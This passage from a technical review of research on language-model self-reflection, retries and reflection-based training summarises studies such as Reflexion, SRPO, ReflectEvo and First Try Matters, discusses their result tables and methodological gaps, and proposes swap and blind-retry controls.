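
| Tasks and model | No reflections | Reflexion | Difference (95% interval) |
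|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | +1.6 (−0.6 to 4.1) |
| MiniWoB, GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | +3.4 (−0.3 to 8.1) |
| MiniWoB, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | −1.3 (−3.3 to 0.8) |
| WebShop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | +6 (0 to 12) |
| WebShop, GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | +16 (8 to 25) |
| WebShop, GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | −4 (−12 to 4) |

Only GPT-5.4 nano's gain in WebShop is clearly different from zero. That gain is large, but it took 3.6 times as many tokens. Two other ways of storing lessons from failures also helped in some of the six settings and hurt in others.

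Advice may work better when it also identifies what to keep. In one WebShop task, GPT-5.4 nano had chosen the right shade of foundation but the wrong product. With ordinary reflections, it tried another product without selecting the shade, then bought the original product again four times. Bai and colleagues' own method, VEX², has a model review all the failures and plan how to use the remaining attempts. In this task, the plan was to keep the shade and change the product, and the next attempt succeeded. They selected this case to illustrate the method, but VEX² also beat retries without reflections in all six settings, by 1.6 to 17 points, and the interval for the gain was above zero in four of them. They tested the plan only as a whole, so we can't tell which part of it helped.

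### Swapping advice between tasks

*SRPO*, short for Self-Reflective Policy Optimization, includes the most detailed swap test, but it swapped reflections during training. (Samanta and colleagues' work on resets uses the same abbreviation for a different method.) An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempts a problem, then writes two to five points of diagnosis and advice. The model next answers the problem without the reflection, and training rewards each token of that answer by

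log P(token | reflection, problem, answer so far) − log P(token | problem, answer so far).

Training therefore teaches the model to produce, without the reflection, the tokens that the reflection made more likely. The final test prompts contain no reflections, so the scores measure how useful the reflections were for training, not how much they help a retry.

| Reflections used in training | AIME'24 | WebShop |
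|---|---|---|
| Model's own, for the same problem | 73.3% | 64.7% |
| Written by a larger model | 71.5% | 62.4% |
| More than ten points long | 70.0% | 60.3% |
| Generic template | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Statement that the attempt was right or wrong | 67.2% | 56.8% |
| Own, with sentences in random order | 66.8% | 56.1% |
| Borrowed from another problem | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| None ("direct retry") | 65.8% | 54.2% |

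The researchers created the mismatched reflections by giving each problem a reflection from another problem in the same training batch, with the two reflections' lengths within 10% of each other. The model scored 6.8 points higher with matched reflections than with mismatched ones on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 8.9 points higher in WebShop.

The smaller differences are less certain. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so long reflections lowered the score by the equivalent of one problem, and the larger model's reflections lowered it by about half a problem. The scores are averages over five training runs, and both differences are in the same direction in WebShop, but the 1.8-point drop from using a larger model is weak evidence that models learn best from their own advice.

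The 7.5-point drop from removing reflections is also hard to interpret. Without a reflection, the two terms in the reward are the same, so the model has nothing to learn from. It should have stayed at its starting score of 45.0% on AIME'24, but it reached 65.8%. Something else must have improved it, so the comparison may not isolate the effect of the reflections. Shuffling a reflection's sentences removed most of the benefit, which is also odd, since each point in a short list of advice should still make sense in any order.

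The matched reflections could also contain much more than advice. In the paper's example, a problem about the area of a triangle, the matched reflection gives the base, the height and the formula, and works out the answer, while the mismatched one recommends modular arithmetic. This example compares a worked solution with irrelevant text. A fairer test of advice would remove solutions from both kinds of reflection.

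Another example shows that a model can give bad advice even when it has been given the answer. The question was how many whole ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan, and the correct option was zero. The model was given that option and asked for a tip that didn't reveal it. It wrote that 20 cubes had gone into the pan and would still be there, and advised checking the period over which to take the average.

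A language model rated the helpfulness of a sample of 500 reflections and gave 67% of them at least 4 out of 5. Among the unsuccessful ones, 42% gave generic advice, 35% misdiagnosed the error, and 23% concerned problems beyond the model's ability. Retries improved by an average of 34% after reflections with the top score and 5% after those with the two lowest scores, though a model may also write better advice on problems it is close to solving.

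Agents often store lessons for later tasks, and the content of those lessons seems to matter less. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*. In one of them, ReasoningBank, written lessons are the only memory. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant lessons, scrambled lessons or strings of symbols made little difference. This suggests that much of the benefit came from having some text there.

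Records of past successes had more effect. In most of the other tests, agents did worse when Zhao and colleagues removed these records or replaced them with records from unrelated tasks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using detailed records instead of summaries, because the records showed only successful runs, while the lessons also drew on failures.

A stored lesson already comes from another task, so swapping it may only replace some general advice with other general advice. In SRPO, the reflection was about the same problem, so a swap removed more information. General advice can still be useful after a swap, as it was with Aphale and Singh's robot instructions.

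Stored lessons can also mislead. Zhao and colleagues examined tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. In most of these failures with Qwen3-32B, the agent pursued a goal suggested by the lessons instead of the user's request. Some of the failures may have been due to chance, since agents' results vary between runs.

### Giving the same repair to another model

In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested whether a repair that works for one model also works for another. They replayed failed agent runs up to a chosen step, replaced the next action, and let a model finish the task. The new action is like precise advice that the model can't ignore, so the experiment separates the quality of the advice from whether the model follows it.

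A repair's value is how much it raises the chance of success compared with keeping the original action. If p(a) is the model's success rate after action a, the value of replacing a with a′ is p(a′) − p(a). Both rates depend on the model that finishes the run.

In one AlfWorld task, the best repair for Qwen2.5-7B was to go to the fridge at the start. The larger Qwen2.5-14B already succeeded from there without help, so that repair had no value for it. The best repair for the 14B model was to go to the fridge at step 20. Using the larger model to choose a repair for the smaller one would therefore have sent the smaller model to the fridge at step 20 instead of at the start.

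Across 60 failed AlfWorld runs, choosing repairs for the 7B model based on its own trial runs raised its success rate by 71 percentage points more than choosing at random. With the same number of trial runs from another model, that advantage was 25 points smaller for the 14B model and 7 points smaller for Llama 3.1 8B. Running more trials didn't make up for using a different model, as 20 runs of the 14B model per repair were about as useful as one run of the 7B model.

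The 14B model's choices lowered its score by 17 points even in cases where it usually failed without the repair. So a strong model's ability to succeed with or without the repair, which makes all the options look alike, may not be the only reason it chooses badly. Liao and Liang also retested 37 runs on which the two models had favoured different repairs. In eight of them, each model did significantly better with the repair it had favoured. In no run did both models do significantly better with the same repair.

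A later version of the 7B model, trained for one round on successful repairs, was the worst judge of repairs for the original. Using its trial runs to choose those repairs lost 55–60 points. The later version no longer needed a repair at 73–82% of the steps where the original had needed one. A stored lesson that was useful before an update may therefore be unnecessary after it.

Some repairs did transfer between models. When the step to change was chosen in advance, the 14B model and Llama usually picked the same AlfWorld action as the 7B model, and their choices worked about equally well. The models mainly disagreed about which step to change. In WebShop, where fewer actions suit every model, another model's choices worked noticeably less well even when the step was chosen in advance. On a set of customer-service tasks, choosing well scored only 10 points higher than choosing at random,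 and using a different model to choose lost 3 of those points.

These results come from replacing actions, so they may not apply fully to written advice, which a model can adapt to its own abilities. Advice from another model can still help. Olausson and colleagues improved GPT-3.5's repairs by giving it feedback from GPT-4. A stronger model may understand the error better but misjudge what the weaker one needs. An experimenter could measure both effects by having two models write advice and giving each model's advice to both.

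### Good feedback that models fail to use

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write feedback using the tested model's earlier attempts, the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. The tested model had up to ten attempts at each problem.

With the feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of AIME problems, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On a set of difficult science questions, the feedback raised its score from 85.9% to 96.5%. But every model scored lower than Jiang and colleagues estimated it would have if it had used all the good feedback. On AIME, even the best models fell 15–25 points short.

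The researchers used o4-mini to classify why two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved some problems. It attributed 63–65% of the failures on a broad exam, about 72% on trivia questions and all on AIME to Claude not using clear, accurate feedback. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The AIME figure rests on very few problems, since AIME has only 30.

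A model that does not "use" feedback may have ignored it, misunderstood it, or followed it and made a different mistake. No model scored above 20% on a task that applied the rules of hexadecimal (base-16) multiplication to ordinary numbers, even after ten attempts, and some of those failures may have happened because the model could not do the calculation. Checking whether each retry changed the step criticised in the feedback would help separate these cases.

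Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of steps in the problem. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Anchoring is another possible cause, because the prompt contained every earlier wrong answer. Raising the temperature did little by itself. Scores rose more when the researchers also drew 25 answers each time and discarded any the model had already tried, but the scores still fell short of the target.

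## Testing loops that have been trained into the model

Developers can train a model to reflect, instead of only prompting it to. This makes a higher score harder to explain, because training may have improved the first answer, the reflection, or the model's use of a reflection, or made the model more likely to change an answer. All of these depend on the same weights, so training aimed at one can affect the others.

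### A grid for before and after training

The simplest test scores the model before and after training under three conditions.

| | First attempt | Blind retry | Reflected retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | A₀ | B₀ | C₀ |
| After training | A₁ | B₁ | C₁ |

B and C count a question as solved if either attempt is right, with the same checker deciding what to retry. The gain in first answers is A₁ − A₀. The overall gain of the loop, C₁ − C₀, includes it. The amount by which training increased the advantage of reflection over a blind retry is

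(C₁ − B₁) − (C₀ − B₀).

Better first answers leave fewer failures to retry, which can shrink this figure, so researchers should report recovery rates as well.

A swap separates writing a reflection from using one. Both models retry the same stored failures, and each receives reflections written by itself and by the other. These recovery rates, in per cent, are invented:

| Reflection in the prompt | Untrained model answers | Trained model answers |
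|---|---|---|
| None (blind retry) | 20 | 35 |
| Written by the untrained model | 25 | 42 |
| Written by the trained model | 32 | 50 |

Training raised the loop's recovery rate from 25% to 50%. Of that 25-point gain, 15 points come from better answers without any reflection. Another 2 come from better use of reflections, since the untrained model's reflections add 5 points for the untrained model and 7 for the trained one. The remaining 8 come from better reflections. The stored failures should come from both models, because questions that only one model got wrong would favour the other.

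A model trained only on its failures might learn to change every answer, so the experimenter also has each model retry questions it answered correctly and counts how many of those answers it changes.

### Rewarding only the reflection

In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal and colleagues trained small models on Countdown puzzles and on APIGen, a set of tasks that require choosing a software tool and filling in its parameters. Training had four steps:

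1. The model attempts a task, and a checker marks the answer right or wrong.
2. After a wrong answer, the model is told that it failed and writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in the conversation.
4. If the second answer is right, training rewards the tokens of the reflection but not those of the answer.

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several outputs for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes eight reflections on one failure, and two lead to a right answer. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, giving 1.73 for the two successful reflections and −0.58 for the other six. Training then makes the successful reflections more likely and the others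 less likely.

A useless reflection also earns the reward if the retry succeeds by luck. *Travel Back To Move Forward*, a 2026 paper on agents, instead rewards a reflection for how much further the new attempt gets than the abandoned one did from the same point. But the abandoned attempt was probably going badly, so it would be fairer to compare against another new attempt from that point, made without a reflection.

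The table shows Bensal and colleagues' results, with recovery rates calculated from the published scores.

| Task and model | Before: first → second attempt | After: first → second attempt | Recovery rate before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen, Qwen-2-1.5B | 32.6% → 34.8% | 48.6% → 52.9% | 3% → 8% |
| APIGen, Qwen-2-7B | 66.4% → 69.4% | 72.2% → 77.3% | 9% → 18% |
| APIGen, Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9% → 70.9% | 68.7% → 74.9% | 17% → 20% |
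| APIGen, Phi-3.5-mini | 47.5% → 50.2% | 52.9% → 56.0% | 5% → 7% |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 6.0% → 10.2% | 34.9% → 45.0% | 4% → 16% |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-3B | 18.8% → 29.0% | 33.9% → 47.3% | 13% → 20% |
| Countdown, Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.7% → 38.0% | 41.6% → 50.3% | 9% → 15% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% → 4.6% | 8.8% → 17.8% | 2% → 10% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.1% → 3.0% | 8.8% → 13.8% | 1% → 5% |
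| Countdown, Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8% → 31.8% | 33.3% → 38.6% | 7% → 8% |

In nine of the ten cases, the trained model did better in one attempt than it had in two before training. Recovery rates also rose in every case, but that doesn't prove that the reflections improved, because a model that has become better at Countdown will also succeed more often on a blind retry. The study includes neither blind-retry cell (B₀ or B₁) and no swap of reflections between the trained and untrained models.

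The published scores allow a partial split of the gain between better first attempts and a higher recovery rate. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the score after two attempts rose by 34.8 points. It would have been 37.8% with the new first-attempt accuracy and the old recovery rate, and 20.6% with the old accuracy and the new recovery rate. The Shapley value, which averages each change's effect over the two orders in which the changes can be applied, is 26.0 points for better first attempts and 8.8 for the higher recovery rate.

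First answers improved surprisingly much, given that training rewarded only reflections. Bensal and colleagues suggest that the models may have become better at reasoning in general, but their other tests give little support for this. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, eight of the ten trained models scored slightly lower than before, and the other two gained at most half a point.

The errors on Countdown suggest a narrower explanation. Qwen-2.5-1.5B broke the rule about which numbers it could use in 73.7% of its first attempts before training and 34.3% afterwards. Equations that missed the target rose from 14.4% to 30.2%. The model may have earned rewards for reflections that restated the rule, and then started following the rule without the reminder. The 7B model, by contrast, missed the target far less often after training but used the wrong numbers more often. Training a copy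 of each model with rewards for its first answers would show whether the reflections were needed.

### ReflectEvo

In *ReflectEvo*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had a model without this training answer questions from 17 datasets, and used an answer key to find its mistakes. The same model then wrote reflections on what had gone wrong and what to do next, and gave a new answer after each reflection. About 14% of the new answers were right.

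Two of the four methods trained the model to reproduce successful reflections and the answers that followed, either together or in separate stages. Of the remaining two, one trained it to prefer reflections that had led to a right answer, and the other to prefer those that GPT-4o judged better.

In the tests, the first answers always came from the untrained model, so better first answers could not inflate the results. The table shows accuracy on two sets of 500 test questions. LogiQA tests logical reasoning, and BIG-bench is a mixture of tasks.

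| Model and questions | Untrained, first attempt | Untrained, second attempt without reflection | Untrained, second attempt with reflection | Best reflection training, second attempt | Trained on answers alone, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, LogiQA | 30.2% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 49.4% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, BIG-bench | 38.2% | 52.4% | 51.0% | 71.2% | 61.6% |
| Mistral-7B, LogiQA | 28.8% | 31.2% | 34.2% | 48.8% | 28.8% |
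| Mistral-7B, BIG-bench | 36.6% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 71.1% | 37.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, LogiQA | 47.6% | 63.0% | 60.0% | 63.0% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, BIG-bench | 61.2% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 78.4% | 74.6% |

Before training, reflection made almost no difference. Second attempts scored 0.1 points lower with reflection than without it, averaged over the three models and all four sets of test questions.

The comparison lacks a condition in which the trained model retries without a reflection. For Llama-3, much of the gain may have come from learning the task. If the version trained on answers alone had also received a second attempt, and had corrected the same share of its errors as the untrained model did without reflection, it would have reached 53% on LogiQA and 70% on BIG-bench, close to or above the best results with reflection training.

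The Mistral results are better evidence for reflection. Training on answers alone barely helped the model, while the best reflection training beat an untrained second attempt without reflection by 18 points on LogiQA and 27 on BIG-bench. These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because they come from whichever of several methods scored highest on the test questions. Training on answers alone also left out the reasoning steps, so comparing against it doesn't isolate the effect of reflection.

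One comparison changed only which model wrote the reflections. The untrained Llama-3 scored 46.2% on LogiQA with GPT-4o's reflections and 36.2% with its own, so it could use better reflections than it wrote, unless GPT-4o's gave away the answers. In another test, the trained Llama-3 corrected other models' mistakes, but it wrote both the reflections and the new answers, so the test could not separate skill at writing reflections from skill at using them.

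Li and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each reflection was to the reasoning in the second attempt. Accuracy rose with similarity on four question sets, but the relationship was absent or slightly negative on mathematics and programming.

The correlation doesn't show that following a reflection led to correct answers. A model that understands a question is likely to write both a relevant reflection and a good solution, and the two will resemble each other even if the model ignored the reflection when it retried. The similarity score also depends on the text of the retry as well as the reflection. Randomly swapping reflections between questions would test for a causal effect.

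### Removing reflection from training

Researchers can also measure what reflection adds by leaving it out of the training. In *MedReflect*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer a medical question, write a follow-up question about its answer, answer that, and then revise. They made four versions of the same 2,000 training examples. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model scored 57.0% before this training. Training on errors followed directly by corrections gave 57.3%. Adding only the follow-up questions gave 63.7%, adding only their answers gave 61.8%, and adding both gave 75.5%.

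This is good evidence that the reflective text mattered in training. But the text contains medical facts as well as self-criticism, and the published scores cover only final answers, so the first answers may have improved too. The researchers also gave the trained model's reflections to the untrained model, whose scores generally rose. This is one condition of the swap test, but it doesn't show that training improved the reflections, because the researchers didn't compare them with a placebo or the untrained model's own reflections.

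Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the first attempt, the reflection and the retry, then trained the model to reproduce successful retries without seeing the reflection. As with SRPO, the aim is a model that no longer needs to write a reflection. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, Qwen3-4B scored 0.87 after this training, compared with 0.06 after ordinary reinforcement learning with about the same amount of computing.

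They also trained a version that made a second attempt without writing a reflection, given the record of its first attempt and a general instruction to try again. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid, this version learned more slowly and finished with a lower score than the full method. This is a much better test of reflection than the one in *R³L* (2026), which removed reflection and retry together. Removing both lowered the GSM8K score from 0.721 to 0.562, but either part could have been responsible.

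*Agent Reinforcement Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) also kept the retries and removed only the reflections. Retries alone added little in that system. The resulting agents scored 2 to 4 points lower than agents with ordinary training on two sets of tasks and 2 points higher on a third.

### Reflection within a single chain of reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, then keep checking it before they reply. A researcher can treat the first answer in the chain of thought as the first attempt and everything after it as reflection and retry.

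In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this for eight open models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 chains per model. A language model read each chain line by line and recorded every line that gave a possible final answer or left only a trivial step to reach one, such as adding two known numbers. Human checkers accepted 94% of 426 sampled candidate answers.

More than 90% of the reflections either kept the previous answer or replaced a correct answer with another correct one. Generally, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a correct one. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

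| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Share of reasoning tokens after first answer | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 17% | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 20% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 25% | 8% |
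| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% | 14% |

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most first answers were already right and had nothing to correct. The models removed between 7% and 19% of the errors in their first answers. Qwen3-8B removed two-thirds of its errors on the fairly easy MATH-500 problems, raising its score from 92.2% to 97.4%, but almost none on AIME 2024. Some of these corrections may not be real, though. If the extractor mistook an intermediate result for an answer, the chain would appear to correct an error that it never made.

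Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning when a small detector found the first answer. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and the model used 30% fewer tokens. The reflections therefore improved accuracy somewhat, but it isn't clear that they were the best use of those tokens. An experimenter could test this by comparing a majority vote over ten shortened chains with one over seven full chains, since both use about the same number of tokens.

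### What training on reflective chains improves

To find out what models learn from such chains, Kang and colleagues made six training sets by cutting successful chains at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two models on each set, using the same number of tokens every time. Chains cut at the sixth answer were longer, so that set covered about half as many problems as the set cut at the first.

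Models trained on the longest chains still scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. Later corrections contributed more when the chains came from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Qwen3-8B, adding 1.15 points while better first answers added 2.65. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections exposed the models to more ways to solve each problem.

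Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In a 7B model, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the gain from later reflection by only 0.1 points. In a 32B model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

Including corrections in the training data didn't help either. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training chains that changed a wrong answer to a right one, from zero to 100%. Whatever the share, the trained models followed a wrong answer with a right one only about 4–6% of the time.

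### Later studies of reasoning chains

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even fewer real corrections. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections changed only the format.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, reached a more negative conclusion with Qwen3 models and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. When the first solution was wrong, later solutions were right only 1–8% of the time, according to rates calculated from their results. Later solutions also changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong answers. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, this seems to contradict Kang and colleagues, who found a rise in accuracy from 67.9% to 70.8%. The results may differ because Kang and colleagues assessed the final answer, while Jiang, Dong and colleagues assessed the later solutions,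 which a model may reject before it replies.

Jiang and colleagues also inserted into Qwen3-8B's reasoning a statement that it had made an error early on. The model properly corrected the error 67.1% of the time during the first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later solutions. In most of the other cases, it changed the wording but kept the faulty reasoning. This resembles the anchoring in Verma's retries, although here the model's earlier work was part of the same chain.

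Some evidence is more positive. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) put a single error into chains of arithmetic or equation solving and asked a small Qwen3 model to find the earliest wrong step. The model picked the right step in a noticeable share of cases. But because it had been asked to find an error, this doesn't show that it would notice one unprompted. All these studies of chains rely mainly on open models, so their results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

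d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, followed small models through training and examined more than a million chains. GPT-4o looked for points where a model abandoned one approach for another. Such changes occurred in about 6% of chains and did not become more helpful as training progressed. On mathematics, a 1.5B model was right in 14% of the chains with a change of approach and 33% of those without one.

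That comparison doesn't show that changing approach does harm, because models may change approach when an attempt is already going badly. Comparing chains for the same problem reduced the gap to about 8 points, but the same explanation could account for the remaining gap.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro avoided this problem with an experiment. They made the 1.5B model answer every mathematics question again after adding a sentence telling it to reconsider, and accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. They didn't use an answer key to pick the better attempt, so an extra random draw can't explain the gain. However, a neutral sentence might have worked as well, for example by giving the model room to finish an incomplete solution.

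The second pass fixed 23% of the wrong answers and changed 23% of the right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, it would raise accuracy for a model that starts below about 51% and lower it for one that starts above that.
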